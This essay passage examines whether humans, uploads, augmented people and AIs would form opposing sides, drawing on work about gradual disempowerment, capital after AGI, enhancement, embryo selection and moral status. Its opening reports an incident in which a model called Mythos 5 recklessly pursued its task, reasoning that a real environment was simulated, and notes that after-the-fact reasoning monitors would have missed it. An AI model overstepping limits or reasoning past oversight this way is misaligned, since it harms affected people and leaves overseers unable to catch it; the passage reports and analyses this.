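Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the exercise.

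An AI can cause this kind of harm in pursuing its task, without any loyalty to other AIs. Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal that people had given it, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it would have spared a system run by AIs. But the incidents do not show that such loyalty is absent either, because each run involved a single Claude instance with no other AI to side with. Evidence of loyalty would be an AI giving up some success at its own task to protect another AI from people.

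Two of Anthropic's follow-up tests bear more directly on whether humans and AIs would form two sides. In one, researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding history. These instances were much more likely to recognise the outputs as coming from real systems. So copies of a model don't always reach the same judgement, and a copy that had no part in a plot might recognise it and report it.

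The other result gives less support to Barnett's expectation that AIs will keep each other in check. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour, but another set of monitors, which look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. They would have protected people no better than monitors that were colluding with Mythos 5.

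## The case that unaugmented humans would be the isolated group

On the third view, unaugmented humans would lose uploads and augmented people as allies, because those groups would no longer gain much from dealing with them. The dividing line would shift to separate those who could keep up with the AIs' economy and pace of life from those who could not.

Unaugmented humans could become isolated without anyone being hostile to them. To an upload running at a hundred times human speed, a human colleague's one-hour lunch break would feel like four days. Even if the upload is fond of the colleague, it will get more done with AIs and other fast uploads, and eventually most of its contracts, news and friendships will come from them. Like them, it will care about the price of chips and electricity, and it will hardly care about the price of food.

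Whether unaugmented humans would be the isolated group depends on how much augmentation achieves and who gets it. If implants and genetic changes add only a little, AIs will surpass augmented people almost as quickly as they surpass everyone else, and the divide will be between biological people and machines. If augmentation adds a lot but is cheap, hardly anyone will remain unaugmented. Unaugmented people will be isolated only if augmentation is powerful enough to keep its users useful to AIs, and many people cannot afford it or do not want it.

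### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the standard account of how people could lose control without a war in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They assume no plot among AIs and no sudden jump in ability. Their argument runs roughly like this:

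1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles, including decision-making and companionship.
3. Firms and states that rely on people lose ground to those that have switched to AI, so even those that would rather keep people feel pressure to switch.
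4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to correct them.

A government funded by taxes on wages depends on its citizens. A general strike cuts its revenue within weeks, and ruining its citizens would ruin its own finances. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax instead, the government could withstand a strike, but it would have to worry about the companies moving abroad. According to *Position*, such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. AI would also give it unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, so people might find it harder to organise against the change.

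There is some historical support for this. Independent Media Institute's *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* (2026) argues that, across thousands of years, the best predictor of shared power is whether rulers depend on revenue drawn broadly from the population, because such rulers have to bargain for it. Causation may partly run the other way, since a government that people trust can tax them more easily. Norway is also an awkward case for the argument because it stayed a democracy after it found oil, but it still needed its people's work and income tax.

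A better counterexample is the support that people already receive when nobody needs their work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. They see no fundamental reason why such payments couldn't continue indefinitely. Rich citizens pay their taxes partly because others would punish them for cheating, and that arrangement could outlast the demand for labour.

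The pensioner in the dispute over land and power stations already lives this way. But the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old, and many have parents they would otherwise have to support. AIs and uploads will never become elderly humans, though an upload might have a parent who is one. So pensions look safer if uploads and augmented people pay most of the tax than if autonomous AIs do, and safer in the first generation of uploads than in the tenth.

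Critics have also raised other objections to the account. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions served people well enough to begin with. If they didn't, people have less to lose, but the feedback that is supposed to correct institutions is also weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios combine a steady loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is questionable, because voters who are losing their incomes but can still vote could interrupt the progress, unless they notice too late or fear that a rival country will carry on without them.

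Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humans in general. On the third view, some people could also remain necessary for longer than others. Suppose a power company stops needing augmented engineers ten years after it stops needing ordinary ones. During those ten years the augmented engineers can still threaten to strike, but they may bargain only for themselves, as unions of skilled craftsmen often did. Unaugmented people would then lose their most useful allies just when they needed them.

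### Whether owning capital would protect them

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that owning the machines would not keep humans in power, even though it might let them live comfortably without jobs, as landlords and shareholders do. It compares human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who controlled politics and owned most of the capital when industry needed enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had become minor players, in some countries without any violence.

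Beren gives several reasons why this could happen again. Wealth moved from land into factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers whom the old owners had not backed. The owners could not have solved this by buying a share of everything, because many of the fastest-growing firms never needed their money. Landlords could set a field's rent by what it would yield, but they had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept the extra income. Shareholders often have little control over managers who know the business better, and they would have even less over an AI firm in an industry that no human understands.

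Even if existing owners lose only a small share of wealth in each round of growth, the losses compound. If each round makes earlier wealth negligible and the owners capture 99% of the new wealth, their share halves after 69 rounds. Beren thinks owners in past economies probably captured less than 50%, and at 50% their share falls below 1% after seven rounds.

The comparison with aristocrats is incomplete, because part of the pressure on aristocrats came from their tenants and servants, who gained bargaining power as factories competed for workers. In an economy run by AIs, no class of human workers would be gaining power. Many aristocrats also joined the winners by investing in railways or marrying industrialists' daughters. An unaugmented person could similarly join the winners by buying an upgrade, which would shrink the group left behind.

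The opposite prediction is that wealth and power would stay with those who already have them. L Rudolf L's main claim in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) is that AI which replaces labour further entrenches existing powers and gives society less reason to care about people. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates the consequence for wealth. Once AIs do all the work, including founding companies, everyone gets about equally good investment advice and earns the same return, so each family's share of the world's wealth stays the same.

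Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, expects shares of wealth to become more unequal. Until now, adding machines has raised wages and held down the return on capital, because machines have needed workers to use them. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. If robots can hold the hammers, this effect disappears, and whoever saves most and earns the highest returns pulls further ahead of everyone else.

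Most people would start from a poor position. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Many of the most promising AI firms are privately held, which keeps small investors out.

Trammell and Patel expect a few human families to end up with nearly everything, while Beren expects AIs to. They differ mainly about whether AIs can own things. In Trammell and Patel's economy, even the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns, while Beren's AI agents build up money of their own. Barnett, like Salib and Goldstein, wants AIs to have property rights so that they have something to lose from a war, but those rights would also let wealth pass from humans to AIs. Humans might have to choose between keeping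 a large share of wealth, which AIs would have reason to seize, and accepting a shrinking share that AIs would have reason to respect.

On either account, capital would not protect unaugmented humans as a group. An unaugmented person with inherited wealth could hire many AIs, even if an upload without savings could not pay for its own electricity. The division would be between those who own capital and everyone else, at least until the owners bought augmentation for themselves and their children. Wealth and augmentation would then tend to go together.

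Governments could spread ownership. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control each gives to citizens:

- A basic income gives people cash, and their only control over the machines is through their votes.
- A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so it keeps receiving dividends if a firm moves abroad.
- "Universal basic capital" gives each citizen shares, with votes in the company.
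- The most extreme version adds a kill switch, with which each citizen could shut down some piece of valuable equipment.

Trammell and Ho admit that the last idea sounds cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous. But it shows that people who lose their jobs would also lose the power to stop production by striking. The switch would restore that power to people who do no work. Trammell and Patel make the related point that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. Either kind of power would distinguish ordinary people from hybrids only if ordinary people alone held the switches, and a clever AI might persuade many of them to sell theirs.

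Taxing capital would be hard because machines can move more easily than people. At a 5% return, an investor who puts all new money into a lower-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the old country. At a 100% return, a year is enough. But according to Trammell and Patel, redistribution would have one advantage over today's, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes as a reward for hard work.

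### Enhancement as a division of its own

The idea that ordinary humans could become an underclass predates the current worry about AI. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes and run the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. The rest, the "Naturals", do low-paid service work. The two classes rarely mix or marry, and eventually they become separate species. This happens because parents want advantages for their children and can buy them, not because a tyrant imposes it.

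In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002), the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted violence between posthumans and ordinary humans. They wrote that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, while ordinary humans might attack first out of fear. They proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes. Gizmodo's half-joking list *Why Cyborgs and Mutants are More Likely to Kill Us than Robots* adds that enhanced humans would want the same land, water and food as everyone else, whereas AIs could live on the Moon.

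The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied to Annas and colleagues in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He argued that any society risks one group deciding to enslave another, and that laws and institutions exist to prevent this and work even though citizens already differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also thought a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with the unenhanced, was much more likely than two species.

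Bostrom's argument is persuasive for a society in which enhanced people are a minority and everyone still depends on the same courts. But it relies on institutions protecting people, and "Gradual Disempowerment" gives reasons why they might stop. If enhanced people and AIs ran the courts, paid for the police and did not need anyone else, unequal ability would matter more than it does now.

Other writers worried about moral standing. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a shared human essence, so changing human nature might undermine equality. He called this essence "Factor X" and thought no single trait could capture it. In 2013, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued that if people have higher moral status than mice, beings with still greater capacities might have higher status than people. These "post-persons" might be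 justified in sacrificing ordinary people in an emergency, so he thought it would be wrong to create them.

Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, answered in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons, and be accountable for what they do, is above it, and getting better at these things does not make someone more of a person. A brilliant judge has no greater right to life than a slow-witted defendant. This seems right about existing people, but it doesn't rule out a second, higher threshold. It also leaves open who would side with whom, because enhanced people who accepted Agar's premise could mistreat others even if it were false.

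Buchanan himself described a more practical way that unenhanced people could be excluded. Every society has a dominant scheme of cooperation that demands certain abilities. Being unable to read, for example, is a serious disability in a modern city but not in a village without writing. If workplaces and markets came to assume enhanced memory or speed, ordinary people would become disabled in the same sense, even though they hadn't changed. This is the most convincing form of the third view because it doesn't depend on contempt for unenhanced people or the emergence of a new species.

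He was optimistic about how enhancements would spread. He thought many would benefit other people as well as the person who has them, as literacy and vaccination do, and that governments would have an economic reason to subsidise anything that made citizens more productive. AI weakens that reason, because a treasury gains little from making a citizen twice as productive if AI does the job for a thousandth of the wage. For enhancements to spread widely, they would have to become cheap before AI made human productivity unimportant, or governments would have to pay for them out of goodwill.

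Robert Sparrow's "Yesterday's Child" (2019) gives a reason to doubt that the enhanced would form a class. If gene editing kept improving, children edited in 2060 would outclass those edited in 2050. Parents could not give the newer edits to a teenager, so each cohort would be the best available for a time and then go out of date.

The augmented would therefore divide by year of birth, or by year of upgrade if they used devices, though an implant wearer might be able to replace only some parts. Someone edited in 2050 could have more in common with an unedited neighbour than with children edited in 2080, which supports Bostrom's continuum and Hanson's comparison with generations. But the unaugmented would still be at the bottom of that continuum. If the abilities needed to take part in the scheme of cooperation kept rising, they would fall out of it first, and the cohort of 2050 would follow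 some years later.

### De Garis on a war among humans

Unaugmented people might also split among themselves. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he calls "artilects" (artificial intellects). "Cosmists" want to build artilects as the next step in evolution, while "Terrans" want to stop the Cosmists because artilects might exterminate humanity. "Cyborgs" (called "Cyborgists" in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*) want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

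Some Cyborgs hope to prevent the war, since if everyone became an artilect there would be nothing left to fight about. De Garis thinks the Cyborgs would bring the war closer. To a Terran, an advanced cyborg and an artilect are almost the same thing, because the added hardware would do far more computing than the original brain. Seeing more cyborgs in daily life would alarm the Terrans and convince them that they had to strike soon, before the cyborgs and artilects became too powerful to defeat. The Cosmists could follow the same reasoning and would prepare for the attack.

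This scenario reverses the hope that hybrids would hold humans and AIs together, because hybrids provoke the conflict while belonging to neither of the main camps. It also closely resembles the pre-emptive attack that Annas and colleagues feared. The fighting would begin before any artilects existed, so both armies would consist of humans, many of them unaugmented. People would choose sides based on whether they thought such machines should be built.

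De Garis's evidence for a war that kills billions is thin. He gets that figure by extending a trend from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars, though no war since has killed as many people as the Second World War. At the end of his talks he asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and the vote usually falls between 40/60 and 60/40. But people who attend a talk on godlike machines aren't typical, and voting yes doesn't show that they would kill for the cause. De Garis says that most of his audience is deeply ambivalent, and ambivalent people tend to make poor recruits for a war of extermination. He says he is deeply ambivalent too, but in a passage from his 2005 book, quoted in joebot's *Countdown to Gigadeath*, he hopes to see at least part of humanity "go Cosmist".

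In a milder version that is easier to believe, campaigners who want to stop advanced AI could come to treat implant wearers and uploads as collaborators, even those who had never supported the AI firms. The rejected hybrids would then have less reason to side with unaugmented humans, who would have helped to isolate themselves.

### Embryo selection for intelligence

Parents can already buy one form of genetic selection for intelligence. After in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose which embryo to implant. According to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Herasight predicts IQ as well as disease, height and longevity, while Orchid Health calculates only health risks. Nucleus Genomics also tests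 for intelligence, and its longer list of traits includes eye colour and left-handedness (Live Science, 2026).

Embryo screening costs from about $6,000 to $50,000, according to The Independent's *Silicon Valley executives are spending up to $50,000 to screen embryos*. A cycle of IVF adds tens of thousands of dollars. Michigan Public reports that the screening companies have had hundreds of customers so far, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies have been born as a result.

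Herasight estimates that choosing among five embryos adds six IQ points, a figure that Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* repeats. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* describes modelling that found a gain of "perhaps a few IQ points". The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics considers the genetic scores used to rank embryos too unreliable to use.

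The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts IQ and how many embryos there are to choose from. It is roughly

gain = 15 × *r* × 0.71 × *m*

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *r* is the correlation between score and IQ. The factor 0.71 reflects the fact that siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population. The last term, *m*, is how far the best of the embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations: 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

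*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post by the geneticist Sasha Gusev on The Infinitesimal, uses 14% of the variation within families as the upper limit on what any polygenic score for IQ could predict. At that limit, the correlation (*r*) between score and IQ is about 0.37, and selecting the best-scoring of ten embryos would gain six IQ points, while selecting from five would gain between four and five. The scores available when he wrote predicted only 4.9%, which would give a gain of under four points from ten embryos.

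Herasight's estimate requires a correlation of nearly 0.5, well above that ceiling. Part of the difference may arise because short tests measure intelligence badly, so a genetic score can predict someone's underlying ability better than it predicts their test result. Gusev notes that a person's IQ result typically changes by eight points when they retake the test within a month.

Parents will often get less than the calculated gain. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* reports that most do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, since they also care about other things, such as disease. And ten healthy embryos is already an optimistic number for one couple.

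If Herasight's six-point figure is right, a selected child would outscore a randomly chosen unselected child about 61% of the time, instead of 50%. Selection would have a larger effect at the top. About 5.5% of selected children would have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3% of others. But even if parents selected one child in a hundred, around 98% of people above 130 would still be unselected.

Gains of that size could not create a separate class by ability. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes hopes of making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give parents far more embryos to choose from. But by Gusev's figures, going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. Families could instead select again in every generation and marry only one another. If each generation gained six points and the gains simply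 added up, a lead of 30 points would take five generations, or about 150 years.

But a class can exist without much difference in ability. Aristocrats did not need to be cleverer than their tenants. If rich families used selection, sent their children to the same schools and believed the children were superior, they could become the "genetically super caste" that critics fear, at least socially, even if selection added six points or none. This would be mainly because of their wealth. Falling prices would weaken such a caste, and *The Practical Guide to Superbabies* predicts that prices will fall as the technology matures, after wealthy people have had it first.

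Six points also wouldn't bring anyone noticeably closer to the pace of AIs. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will reach working age in the mid-2040s and, much like an unselected classmate, will have to find a place in whatever economy AIs have produced by then.

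## Substrate, descent or shared values as the test of who is on humanity's side

Almost everyone would agree that a child selected as an embryo belongs with the rest of humanity, but uploads and AI agents are harder cases. Philosophers and futurists have proposed three tests for them: what they are made of, whom they descend from and what they value. Most of these writers were asking who deserves moral concern or which successors humanity should welcome, not whose side a being would take.

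### Substrate

A being's substrate is the material it thinks with, such as neurons or computer chips. The simplest test of belonging counts living human tissue as "us" and everything else as "them".

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) give the standard argument against the substrate test in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they run on. They argue that rejecting this principle would be like racism, because whether a being runs on silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. Bostrom (2001) had already called "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*.

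The principle leaves open whether a computer could be conscious. If silicon cannot support consciousness, an upload and its original do not have the same experience, and the principle does not apply to them. Equal status also doesn't settle how to treat unusual minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how a four-year prison sentence should apply to an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. It could mean four years by the clock, which the upload would experience as millennia, or four years of the upload's own time, which would pass in a couple of days.

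The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring humans as such in *The Human Prejudice*. He did not claim that humans have any special importance in the universe. On the contrary, his argument starts from the idea that nothing does. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important from its point of view.
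2. Critics who say that species membership is irrelevant put something else in its place, such as rationality or self-awareness.
3. If those qualities count because they matter to us, then being human can count too, since it also matters to us.
4. If the critics say that those qualities are simply better, they are relying on the cosmic ranking that they claim to have given up.

Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than people and who conclude that the world would improve if they painlessly removed either our prejudices or us. Someone who judges beings only by their qualities might have to help the aliens. Williams thought we should instead ask "Which side are you on?", a question that Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes in discussing an alien attack. He compared loyalty to one's species with loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group, and he knew how much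 lying and violence people have excused in the name of such loyalties. Peter Singer, one of the critics he had in mind, accepted that we might have to side with the aliens. If a fair and well-informed judge really found no other way to avoid much greater misery, Singer wrote, we should reject the instinct to stand by our species.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu tried to show that species can't be what matters by arguing that if we discovered half of humanity had been silicon-based all along, we probably wouldn't mind much. Grau replies that this shows only that chemistry doesn't matter. Williams defended the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and which people form by living with one another, so neighbours who turned out to be silicon would still be human in that sense.

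This reply defends Williams's view by giving up the substrate test. If silicon people can be human because of the life they share with us, an upload that still phones its sister every Sunday has a good claim to be human too. Its claim is weaker than the silicon neighbours' because everyone would know from the start that it was a new kind of thing, but that is a fact about its history rather than its material.

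Uploads and AIs also undermine one of Williams's reasons for thinking that favouring humans differs from racism. He pointed out that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and demand a justification, whereas other animals never will. Uploads could demand one from the start, in the voice of a family member.

### Descent

Hanson's Quillette essay uses ancestry rather than material as the test of who is on humanity's side. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever in them codes for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. On this definition, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies, such as laughter, friendship and a liking for music, markets and law, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they build. He therefore calls AIs "literally our descendants", and argues that natural selection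 favours instincts to support our descendants, however strange those descendants are. He credits the phrase "mind children", meaning such descendants, to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Hanson offers the analogy of someone who argues that nobody should be allowed to leave Earth, because space is so big that the people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. He says the mistake is to take sides in a rivalry with people who don't exist yet and who will be the children of people living here.

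*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the cultural evolution blog *On Memetics*, rejects his definition. It argues that humans carry several separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. AIs may inherit our culture, but they won't inherit our DNA unless someone makes a great effort to pass it on. People who object to being replaced are therefore not making an evolutionary mistake, since this is one lineage "complaining about competition with another lineage".

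This is a good objection to Hanson's appeal to natural selection, because selection doesn't generally make creatures spend their resources on unrelated successors. It doesn't show that people would be wrong to regard AIs as their children. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their DNA, and they aren't making a mistake about biology. But they chose those children, usually knowing something about them, and didn't immediately give them control of the household.

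A harder problem for the descent test is that almost everything passes it. A language model trained on the writings of millions of people descends from all of them, whether or not it is aligned, so ancestry can't distinguish an AI that faithfully serves a farmers' cooperative from one that is hiding its aims. Shared ancestry also doesn't prevent conflict. Britain and Germany fought each other for four years in the First World War, although King George V and Kaiser Wilhelm II were both grandsons of Queen Victoria.

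Hanson concedes something close to this. He writes that it might make sense to promote one's own side once people live both on Earth and in space. He also allows some earlier hostility from those who expect their own descendants to do badly in space. His point about promoting one's own side applies to any conflict in which humans, uploads and AIs already live side by side.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's companion principle for descent is that how a being came to exist makes no difference to its moral status. They add that its makers may still have special duties to it, as parents have to their own children. Those duties don't guarantee that the being will be loyal to its makers in return.

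### Hanson's ratings of three futures

In June 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan argued with Hanson about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on an economy run by ems. On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked him to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the em economy, and the em economy if humans went extinct within a year.

Hanson took the first to mean a future in which no AI of any kind ever appears and humans carry on until they die out naturally, and he rated it 2. He rated reaching the em stage 5, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of continuing further. He lowered that to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later, a loss of one thirtieth of the three points gained by reaching the em stage.

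Caplan replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson answered that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. He also mocked the view that only creatures made of atoms with "exactly eight protons" could matter. (Eight protons make an oxygen atom, and oxygen is most of the body by weight.)

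Caplan and Hanson disagree about how to value a hypothetical outcome, not about what will happen. Caplan wrote that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind, and Hanson's 4.9 was his rating of a hypothetical that Caplan had set him. Caplan could have accepted every forecast in Hanson's book and still been appalled by that rating. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks readers to judge the book by its forecasts and not by the value they place on the scenario.

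Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether ems count as people and as the continuation of humanity. In another post on Econlib, Caplan complained that Hanson quietly assumes in his book that "ems are just as human as you or me". He thought a neutral author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, and Hanson spent about 2%. Hanson rejects the substrate test and accepts a broad version of descent, so he thinks most of what matters would survive the extinction of biological humans, while Caplan thinks almost none of it would. Whether ems feel anything may well be a matter of fact, but the two could observe the same ems for a long time and still disagree about it.

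One reader doubted that biological humans could go extinct once ems existed. Building a human genome and the cells to carry it looks easier than scanning a brain, so ems could bring humans back. That would make Caplan's disaster reversible if ems wanted to reverse it.

### Shared values

Many writers on AI risk think that what a being wants matters more than its material or ancestry. Yudkowsky's reason is that value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by goals that differ from human ones in even one respect could be worth almost nothing. For example, a civilisation with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever.

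A toy example shows how a small difference in values could do so much damage. Ann and Ben have ten units of effort to divide between happiness and variety. Ann values the amount of happiness multiplied by the amount of variety, while Ben cares only about happiness. As long as law and custom keep at least four units on variety, Ben will choose six of happiness and four of variety. Ann values that at 24, and the best possible division, five of each, at 25. If Ben gains complete control, he puts all ten units into happiness, which leaves no variety and is worth nothing to Ann. Two goals that lead to nearly the same choice in ordinary conditions lead to very different choices when someone pursues one of them to the limit, an effect that writers on alignment call "extremal Goodhart".

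Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether humans would pass this test among themselves. Some of his friends would be content with wonderful experiences inside a simulator, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a future that has lost its value. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, have similar brains and upbringings and often read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Selfishness also puts people's values in conflict, since each person wants things for themselves.

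Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies that a person should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves a year from now if a new book or a love affair has changed them slightly. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would do much better than a paperclip maximiser.

Carlsmith cites a reply to the fragility argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who compares values to faces. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but software trained to produce pictures of faces almost never leaves off the nose. The danger depends on which mistakes training tends to produce, and the fragility argument alone doesn't establish that.

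Carlsmith suggests that people with different values live together largely because nobody gets to be dictator. Ann was protected by the minimum set by law and custom, not by any similarity between her tastes and Ben's. But he warns that AIs could balance one another's power and still leave nothing for humans, so some of the power has to belong to those who care about people.

One reader objected that if powerful newcomers with different values were bad for us in themselves, ordinary population growth would be bad too. This is an argument against treating a difference in values as dangerous by itself. But the reader made an exception for AIs that are warlike, stay outside human culture or form a natural coalition against humans, and whether AIs would be like this is the main point in dispute.

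Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has asked when an AI that was not aligned with humans would still be morally valuable. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. He very tentatively guessed that unaligned AIs, flourishing in their own way, would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought further reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

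Christiano suggests that people who expect to be happy with whatever AIs do usually think of AIs as children. He says one could as easily compare them to PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy and maximising some strange goal descended from profit, though he considers neither comparison accurate. A later reply, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that people who put a low value on unaligned AI often have a stereotype in mind, most commonly the paperclip maximiser.

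Christiano's best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation, much as ours did outside one. Before handing over control, its makers would check whether it would be generous to strangers in their position. It could pass even if it shared none of our tastes in food, music or family life, because the test is about how it treats others. The values that matter most to this test may therefore be a willingness to return favours and keep to fair terms.

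### How the five parties score

The table applies the tests to the five parties in the dispute over whether AI-run firms may own land and power stations. Descent has separate columns for genes and culture because Hanson and his critic disagree about what the word means.

| Party | Human tissue | Human genes | Human culture | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
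| Worker with an implant | Yes, apart from the device | Yes | Yes | Probably, unless the device changes them |
| Upload | No | No | Yes | Probably, if the copy is accurate |
| Three-person firm | Only its people | Only its people | Yes | Its people probably, its agents uncertain |
| Autonomous AI | No | No | Yes | Perhaps if it serves the cooperative, no if it is misaligned |

Every party has inherited human culture, so that column doesn't distinguish between them. The tissue and gene columns match for all five, which suggests that people who appeal to genetic ancestry and those who appeal to flesh and blood would draw the same line in practice.

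The tests conflict most over the upload. A woman's grandchild has about a quarter of her genes and hardly any of her memories, while her upload has her memories and none of her genes. Anyone who calls both family is using more than one test. The opposite conflict could arise if the worker's implant writes to the brain and its maker used it to change what the worker wants. The worker would still meet the tests of tissue, genes and culture, and fail only the test of values.

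Genetic enhancement might eventually blur the genetic test as well, though a person with an implant or six extra IQ points would still belong to the species. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, applies Williams's argument to the debate over enhancement, whose supporters tend to hold that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is morally irrelevant.

In the dispute, it seemed possible that the pensioner, the upload and the firm would side against the worker and the autonomous AI. None of the columns divides them this way. Grouping by tissue or genes would put the worker with the pensioner. Grouping by culture would put everyone together, and grouping by shared values would at most separate the misaligned AI from the rest.

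### Deserving concern and taking sides

A test can correctly identify who deserves concern and still predict poorly who will side with whom. Parties with little in common often become allies. Churchill had detested the Soviet government for over twenty years, but in 1941 Britain allied with the Soviet Union because both were fighting Germany.

If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about substrate, a conscious upload deserves as much concern as its original did, but conscious uploads could still attack a city. Christiano similarly distinguishes an AI whose welfare matters from an AI that wants good things. He worries that compassionate people will argue that an AI's welfare matters and believe they have shown that it wants good things, especially once companies can design AIs to seem sympathetic. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, treat creating dangerous AIs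 and mistreating AIs that merit concern as separate dangers. They argue that avoiding both would be extremely hard because the dangers interact.

Williams's test is a partial exception, because being loyal to a group already means taking its side. If enough people feel loyal to their species, that will affect whom they join. But human loyalty can't be used to predict how an AI would choose, and it could lead humans to shut out uploads that would have been glad to help.

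Dependence, property and the ability to check another party's intentions look like better predictors.

Dependence is the most direct of these, since a camp that controls an upload's electricity or an implant's updates can force a choice. But dependence produces obedience more reliably than loyalty, and it can end abruptly. A worker who finds another company to maintain the implant is free to change sides. Mutual dependence should last longer, because neither party can leave without a significant loss.

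Owners have a stake in the rules that protect their property, so ownership should predict alliances well while a dispute stays within the law. Once the courts lose control, property claims hold only if they are backed by force, and owners may have to turn to whoever has that force for protection.

The ability to check a party's intentions affects whom others will accept as an ally more than whom that party would like to join. Suppose a town is choosing who should run its power station during a conflict. A loyal operator would do 10 worth of good, and a disloyal one would do 200 worth of harm, so the town should hire an operator only if it is more than 95% sure of their loyalty. An upload born in the town, which almost certainly shares its values but which engineers can't examine, might be 90% likely to stay loyal. Hiring it would mean an expected loss of 11. The town would do better to hire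 an AI that cares nothing for the town but whose intentions the engineers have checked and found 99% reliable for this job, because the expected gain is 7.9.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that such checks would have to verify what a general-purpose mind is trying to do, because its makers cannot test it in every situation it might meet. They also argue that good aims might last, because most minds that can rewrite themselves should protect the aims they already have. Gandhi, for example, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people, because he did not want people killed. This argument is less reassuring when a supplier can rewrite the mind of an upload or implant wearer.

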